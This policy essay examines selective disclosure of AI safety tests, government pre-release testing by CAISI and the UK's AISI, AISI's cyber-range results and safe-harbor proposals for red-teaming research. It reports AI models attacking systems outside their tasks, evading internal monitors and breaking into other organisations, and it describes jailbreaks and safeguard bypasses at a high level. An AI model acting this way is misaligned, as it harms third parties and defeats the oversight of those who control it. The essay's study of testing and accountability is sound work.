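Unravelling also needs a single scale that everyone accepts, but people in AI often dispute the measurement itself. For example, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute got different results when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its task. Tests can be inconclusive too. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces a good test result and keeps quiet about a bad one. Buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one, so they think somewhat better of a bad product than they should.

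In other respects the theory is too pessimistic. According to Smith's notes, managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's admission that Astra sometimes evaded its internal monitors may be an example. Concealment can also be expensive if someone discovers it. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In the example with a 75% chance of testing, an expected penalty worth 10 points would lead the company to hide only scores above about 75.9, instead of those above 66.7.

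Kartik and colleagues' main result is that a second source of information can lead a company to disclose more or less. If concealment carries a penalty, the company discloses more, because it expects the other source to move the regulator closer to the truth anyway. If disclosure itself harms the company, the company discloses less, because the other source may correct an overly harsh reading of its silence without that harm. The sources in their model all have an interest in the outcome, but the reasoning depends on how informative the second source is, so it probably extends to outside evaluators. More outside testing could then lead a developer to publish less of its own evidence, at least where publishing exposes trade secrets and concealment carries no penalty.

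### A measured case: antidepressant trials

Outsiders can rarely measure selective disclosure, because they would need the unpublished results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had these results for antidepressants. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse it, and later submit the results with the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

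| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but in the FDA's full set, only 38 of 74 (51%) were. The drugs still worked better than placebo on average, but the benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Eleven trials that the FDA had not judged positive were published as positive. In each of them, the main result that the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable finding.

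This is strong evidence of selective publication but weaker evidence that the companies caused it, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the papers or journals had rejected them.

In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's judgement, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. In between, new rules had required researchers to register clinical trials publicly and companies to report results. Dye's model would predict this improvement if more people could see that a trial existed, though the comparison cannot prove that the rules caused it. One drug, vilazodone, had five unpublished trials, all of them negative and none with a public registry number. Journals published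 its two positive trials, which both had registry numbers.

Like the drug companies, AI developers have money at stake, run tests that outsiders can't count, and can decide after seeing the results which measure to put first. Someone who reads only a system card, like a doctor who reads only the journals, sees only the results that were published.

The FDA, however, had records of the negative trials. No public body holds a comparable record of AI tests, so a researcher repeating Turner's study for frontier models would have nothing to compare the system cards with. Drug trials also have a main outcome fixed in advance and test a fairly stable product, whereas a developer can change an AI model, its tools and its safeguards within weeks. Turner's figures concern how well the drugs worked, so they don't show how often companies withheld evidence of harm.

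Outsiders with an account can test a released AI model far more cheaply than a doctor can run a clinical trial. Developers also don't always want their models to look harmless. Skill at cyberattacks worries regulators but may impress customers who want help with security, and OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Evidence of a dangerous ability may therefore become public more readily than evidence that safeguards failed or that a model misbehaved during internal use.

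How much a reader can infer from a developer's silence depends on the subject. Large developers routinely test for cyber and biological risks, so if a system card leaves one of those out, the reader has good reason to suspect a bad result. The reader can infer much less from silence about an unusual test, an earlier version or an internal incident, because outsiders often don't know whether there was anything to report.

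## Voluntary testing by government institutes

A government institute that tests a model before release knows that the test took place and what the results were, even if the developer publishes nothing. The US and UK governments get this knowledge through agreements with developers. A developer gives the institute access to a model, the institute tests it on dangerous tasks, mostly related to national security, and the developer receives the results. Unlike a licensing authority, the institute cannot demand a model or stop the release of one that did badly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK's AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

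### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

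The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, describes the main terms in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers give CAISI their models before public release, and CAISI can test them again afterwards. Developers often provide the models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across government may take part in the testing. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use secrets about weapons or government networks that they couldn't share with a company's staff.

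CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May is a poor measure of their depth, since a few days of standard tests and a month-long study would each count as one. The announcement includes no minimum testing time and no commitment to publish. The only response to a bad result it mentions is "voluntary product improvements". CAISI could warn the developer and tell other agencies, and a company that ignored such a warning would take a legal and political risk, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

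CAISI's own position is hardly more secure. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it the role of the industry's main contact for testing, and a later secretary could give that role to someone else. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's page about the new agreements was gone on 11 May, six days after the announcement. The department gave no immediate explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later cited unnamed people who said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

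The same people said that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing and sharing results within the government. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that the reports had not resumed.

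The public lost these results because of a government decision, which the developers' consent to testing did not prevent. OpenAI had argued to officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power, and had asked policymakers to give the center more money.

The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

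In the autumn, after President Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from 12 October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

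Critics fear that political staff could change or mute findings to please the industry. Others think a center closer to the president might get more attention and money. Outsiders have little way to tell which is happening as long as the center publishes nothing.

The center's purpose has also become less clear. In September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to audits and outside evaluations, all voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up or hire their own evaluators. One possible role is classified work, which most private evaluators cannot do.

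### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order behind these changes, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with defending government computers, but Section 3 covers model testing and gave officials 60 days to build two things.

The first was a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials also had to choose a threshold on it. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model".

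The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, which address some of developers' usual objections to outside testing.

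The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still comply with the order. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an unsigned draft had allowed 90 days. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A full 30 days would be just long enough for the 20 business days that are normal for an independent evaluation under the AEF-1 standard.

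The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model even if it was very good at helping someone make a pathogen or had learned to evade its developer's monitors. CAISI's agreements are broader on paper, since they refer to national security in general.

The order bars the use of Section 3 to create any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models, so an NSA finding has no legal effect on a model's release date. Taking part in the testing may itself delay a release. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. It added that the framework could become the basis for heavier federal oversight. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, had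 warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment and hold back innovation.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. An official said that it had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use, or a date on which companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

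The most detailed criticism, Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The order also has no criteria for trusted partners, although that status gives a company early use of the most advanced models. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's, assess models for the agencies. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. She accepts that this would take extra time and resources but thinks it would be manageable. Under her proposal, government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

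Liu's plan would make errors less likely, but the public would still see very little. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on published questions and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Those reasons don't apply to the rules of the framework, such as how long testing lasts and who receives the result. They also don't obviously apply to a list of the models the government has tested, which would reveal no test questions and would let readers learn more from a developer's silence about a test.

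### How the UK lost access and got it back

AISI began work in November 2023 and has built its reputation on early access to models. It still relies on persuasion. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to work with developers on technical standards. Events in September and October 2026 tested how much it could rely on their cooperation.

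On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved US organisations. AISI did not receive it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain the decision to ITPro, but said when announcing the model that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

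Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold its new model from Britain. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times' reporting, says that nobody had confirmed this. It quotes a British government source as saying that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer get the most advanced models.

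On 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date in a parliamentary recess, but he did not mention Mythos.

De Zoete wrote to Byrne the same month and confirmed that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as adding that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He gave GPT-6 Astra as his example. This careful wording would be accurate even if AISI could not test an important model.

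On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the report, adds that Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

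AISI had tested Astra before its release on 3 September, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with a policy that applies to every model. US agencies may have finished with Astra by then. If not, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption lasted 40 days if it is counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

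Only part of this account comes from named sources. Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter establish that AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed people, including a senior official who defended it, and the evidence for the reversal comes from a newspaper report. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials. That is likely, given Anthropic's reference to the US government, but neither party has confirmed it.

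AISI's later work supports the report that access resumed, at least for OpenAI's models. On 1 December the institute published results from tests of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled.

### The home government as a second gatekeeper

A foreign institute that wants to test an American model may need permission from both the developer and the US government. If one company refuses AISI access, the institute can still study other companies' models, but a request from the White House can block its access to models from every leading American developer in the same week.

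According to Politico's reporting, as relayed by enikos.gr, the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had recently experienced what that displeasure might lead to. In June the US government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company announced that it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). According to Minval Politika, the authorities imposed the controls after discovering a way around the models' safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including employees of American AI companies, from using the models, and Anthropic kept its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks.

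A bad test result can hold up a model, even though neither the testing agreements nor Order 14409 gives the US government a veto. The government has other laws it can use, and it has used one of them after finding a flaw. A developer that volunteers a model for testing therefore has to consider what officials may do with the findings.

The White House has a reasonable case for going first. If a model can break into well-defended networks, each week of warning gives the government time to repair its own, and sharing the model with more organisations creates more places it could leak from. The UK government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders". Even a model that only American organisations can use can harm other countries, since AI models have already reached foreign systems during testing, including an Australian government website.

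If the press reports are right, Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing, and his office also asked developers to keep their models from AISI. Over one summer, the public lost access to the American institute's findings, and the British institute lost some of its access to models.

### What AISI has found

AISI's work on cyberattacks is the clearest recent example of what voluntary access can yield. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small and weakly defended network. It then built harder simulations, known as cyber ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

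Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network, which has separate systems of accounts and permissions for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual machines. Each model began on a computer with security-testing tools and a network connection, but without an account on the company's Windows systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account. Scoring is easy because it only requires checking whether the model produced the right string.

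In Zero Energy, a model had to discover weaknesses that the builders didn't know about, because they had planted no route to the goal. In The Last Ones, they had planted one on purpose, so a model could succeed by finding it.

| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
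| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, probably in its fastest run, and quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it".

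AISI published a long list of reasons for caution:

- Nobody was defending the network, and no AI system was responding to the attack.
- AISI had switched off one Windows protection for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could skip the outer machines that they were supposed to break into first.

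The last of these is the most damaging, because it gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. It affects the comparison between models less, provided Sol faced the same router. "Every completed run" also excludes any run that stopped early.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' skill, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the score, but it would be a misleading description of the danger to a company whose staff watch its network around the clock. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says the tests don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than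 many real networks, and advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days.

An outsider with an ordinary account could not have run this test, because the safeguards would have interfered. The US Government Accountability Office did test four released chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that it got past the safeguards of all four. Covert testing needs no agreement with the developer, but it is possible only after release and on the version that customers get.

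Paying customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for almost three months before the public could read AISI's result about Zero Energy. Officials and OpenAI may well have known about it sooner.

AISI has also published findings unfavourable to the companies. It reported that Astra attacked systems outside its task, and it described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 after Anthropic admitted that its agents had broken into other organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release tests.

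### Trust and compulsion

De Zoete's phrase about trusted relationships suggests an argument that institutes get more from developers through voluntary cooperation than they could through legal compulsion. A law has to specify what a developer must hand over, and a reluctant company will hand over nothing more. Good testing often depends on things that are hard to write into a law, such as an engineer who will explain a strange result, a quick repair when the connection fails, or access to a version of the model that didn't exist when the law passed. NIST similarly says it drafted CAISI's agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with changes in AI.

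Developers also benefit from this testing, because government evaluators can test for dangers that a company lacks the clearance to study and may find flaws before criminals do. These benefits probably explain some of OpenAI's support for CAISI. They also give a developer a reason to grant generous access to an institute that it trusts to keep secrets and get its facts right.

Voluntary arrangements based on trust can give government institutes extensive access. Developers have repeatedly given CAISI and AISI access to models without safeguards, which many private evaluators would like to have. This is much weaker evidence that compulsory testing would secure less access, because neither the US nor the UK has run a compulsory testing programme for frontier models to compare it with.

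An institute that depends on developers for access has a reason to avoid offending them, as METR has acknowledged about itself. AISI's critical reports suggest that it has resisted this pressure, though outsiders cannot see any findings it chose not to publish. A developer may also refuse access to the model that matters most. Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, the two subjects that a security institute would most want to examine. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill in November 2026 to make pre-release reviews mandatory. He argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

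A British law might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A duty that applied to models on sale in the UK would not have covered one that only American organisations could use. A broader duty would have left Anthropic with a British legal demand that conflicted with an American request, and most of the company's staff, computers and customers are easier for the American government to reach. According to the Telegraph, AISI regained access because a minister lobbied the White House. An American law would help American agencies, but AISI would still have to wait for access.

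Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore think AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to do more research on how to verify what AI companies and agents do, and to help British testing firms meet a recognised standard. They also want it to build up Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. None of this work requires developers to give AISI access to unreleased models, but it cannot show what those models can do.

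## Terms of service that deter adversarial research, and proposals for safe harbors

Adversarial research, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, and much of it involves doing things that customers have agreed not to do. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four released chatbots without telling the developers beforehand. A graduate student with paid accounts could try the same thing, but would break the customer terms of at least two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

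### What the terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which form a contract, and its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Developers write these rules to stop misuse, but several also apply to safety research.

The clearest example is the ban on bypassing safeguards. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid individual customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses used the same words. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking (getting a model to produce something its safeguards should have stopped) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document. Researchers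 can therefore ask for permission, but only from the company whose safeguards they want to bypass.

Anthropic also bans the use of its models to design biological or chemical weapons, write malware or produce instructions for self-harm. To find out whether a model will help with any of these, a researcher has to ask it to, and the request may look identical to a criminal's. Anthropic allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, so a researcher can use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in a client's network but needs Anthropic's agreement to look for them in Claude itself.

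Reverse engineering is working out how a product is built by studying it from outside. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its models, and its *Business Terms* also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks". A study that used output probabilities to estimate a model's size could fall under this ban.

Bans on building competing models can also restrict research. OpenAI's individual customers may not use outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's policy is broader and forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation. Read literally, it would require an academic to get Anthropic's permission before training a small lie detector on transcripts of Claude's answers, even though the detector would not compete with Claude.

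A study that needs 300 attempts at a task needs software to run them. OpenAI's terms for individuals ban automated extraction of outputs, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) generally allow automated use only through an API, a connection meant for software developers. So a careful researcher will use the API and accept its commercial terms.

Developers enforce these terms mainly by suspending accounts. OpenAI can do so if it determines that a customer broke the terms, or that the customer's use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Anthropic can act on suspicion, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. A banned customer may not return under another account. Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes could harm it in any way, "including reputational harms". A researcher whose results could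 embarrass Anthropic can't know in advance whether the company will use that clause against them.

Both companies accept appeals, but a suspended researcher has little to gain from a legal claim because each company caps its liability at the customer's recent fees or $100, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows.

Companies need some of this power, because they should be able to immediately cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack, without first proving it to anyone. Anthropic also states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean that a customer has broken the rules. But its monitoring also affects research, because Anthropic trains on conversations it flags for safety review, even if a consumer has opted out of training. Training on a researcher's prompts may help make the next model safer, but it may also spoil them as a test of that model.

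### What seven companies' policies looked like in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies in effect at seven companies around the start of that year.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Explained its enforcement | Gave users reasons | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, then also academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
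| Google | None | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Adversarial tests allowed if the researcher reported harmful outputs | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta each kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises gave little protection to anyone with unwelcome findings. OpenAI broadened its protection in late January 2024 after seeing an early draft of the paper, but the researchers still found the new wording ambiguous. They also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research, and received no answer.

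The evidence about the policies is strong because anyone could check them, but the evidence about suspensions is thinner. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The researchers gave no totals and withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity. Their one detailed case is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who studied whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation, which cost him hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop him from opening new ones.

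The evidence of deterred work consists of informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to others before starting, and who studied milder attacks than the ones they thought important, such as attacks on text instead of images. Some shared findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could publish. In a later talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some feared hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies.

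This sample could understate or overstate deterrence. It leaves out everyone the rules deterred entirely, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, but the people in it wanted a safe harbor and had reason to remember the worst cases. The paper cites dozens of published studies that broke through the safeguards of commercial models, and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so deterrence clearly did not stop the field. It may have changed what people studied and which models they used. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the work was on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Researchers can download Llama and attack it on their own computers without risking an account.

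In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for US policymakers, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write that companies discourage adversarial research by "implicitly threatening to ban" those who demonstrate flaws. This is a fair description of the contracts, but it goes further than the evidence on how companies usually behave. The only figure close to a count of deterred researchers comes from social media, where more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

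Developers run researcher access programs that give selected outsiders free credits, earlier access or deeper access. These programs help the people admitted, but the company chooses them, often doesn't notify the applicants it rejects, and doesn't have to give anyone a reason. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues they had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. Anthropic now has programs that adjust its safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A biologist may get fewer refusals as a result, but the company still chooses who gets in, and its critics have to apply to it like anyone else.

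### Legal exposure in the United States

A developer can close a researcher's account without going to court. It could also sue the researcher for breach of contract, and two federal statutes add to the legal risk.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could claim that a customer who defeats a model's safeguards has exceeded their access, though they note that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models. Many violations are also crimes, but in 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it applies to research on security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot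 for racial bias.

The other statute is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The owner can sue, and breaking a lock wilfully for commercial gain can be a crime. Security researchers already have an exemption. The US Copyright Office considers requests for new exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in October 2024 it considered one for "trustworthiness" research on AI, including research on biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) supported the request, arguing that these researchers lacked protection comparable to that for security research. It cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence that the lack of protection was likely to deter them.

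The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the harms arose "from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes her colleague Suzy Wilson as saying the decision was not a comment on the research itself. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these requests, took a different view. In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) complained that companies use access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, citing software vendors that resist research into flaws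 as one example.

Perlmutter was probably right about suspensions, because an exemption from a copyright rule won't reopen an account that a developer closed for a breach of its terms. But the refusal leaves researchers without a clear answer if a developer claims that its safeguards are locks under section 1201. The next rulemaking round is due to end in 2027.

The legal threats against researchers that Longpre and colleagues cite come from computer security and social media. Their nearest example from AI is OpenAI's response to the *New York Times* copyright suit. OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Because OpenAI was defending itself against another large organisation, the case is weak evidence of how likely a student is to be sued, though a student would be much less able to afford a legal dispute.

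### The legal safe harbor

A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue people who do good-faith research within published rules. In the version Longpre and colleagues drafted, the company promises not to bring DMCA claims against researchers, to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive any of its own terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

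Protection under the proposed safe harbor depends on what people do, not on who they are or where they work. The idea comes from an earlier proposal to protect researchers and journalists who study social media. Researchers act in "good faith" if they work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote safety. This definition follows the Justice Department's, but covers more than security.

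The promise covers tests of how an AI system behaves, including attempts to produce outputs that the usage policy forbids. It doesn't cover disrupting the service, testing systems that the company has declared off limits, or deliberately looking at other people's data. A researcher who accidentally finds such data has to stop, report it and delete every copy.

Researchers must report flaws promptly, then keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. This gives the company time to fix the flaws without letting it block publication permanently.

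If a company and a researcher disagree about whether the researcher acted in good faith, someone other than the company must be able to decide, a condition Longpre and colleagues call the most important. The researcher would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. In software security, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* tells companies and researchers to settle such disagreements by common best practice, and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

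A company's safe harbor promise binds only that company and covers only civil claims, and no company can fix either limit alone. Some material, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate whatever the purpose, and a developer can't authorize researchers to break the law. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines for such cases and perhaps create a safe harbor in statute.

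### The technical safe harbor

Researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody will sue them. A technical safe harbor is a company's promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, to review suspensions fairly and to restore access after a mistake. The promise includes not limiting research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests.

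A technical safe harbor is harder to design than a legal one, because the company must often decide within hours whether an unknown user asking about nerve agents is a researcher. One of two approaches Longpre and colleagues propose is to let trusted universities, nonprofits or public bodies approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own API keys, give access to the people it vouches for and answer for any misuse. Meta has tried a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

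The other is a fair review after the event, made easier by registration. In the outline they give, it works like this:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, with their institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics that the work will touch.
2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they can suspend the account.
3. If they find one, they check that the institution is a recognised one, that the violations match the registered topics and dates, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early.
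4. If the project passes and the company is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it then gives its reasons to the researcher's supervisor or organisation.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a fair time, such as 30 days. The company may ask the university to confirm that it stands by the work.

Step 3 involves recognised institutions, so this form of the technical safe harbor protects fewer people than the legal one. Longpre and colleagues see a related danger in the other version, in which a company could choose very few partners or leave out its critics. They suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing power with researchers, should help choose the partners.

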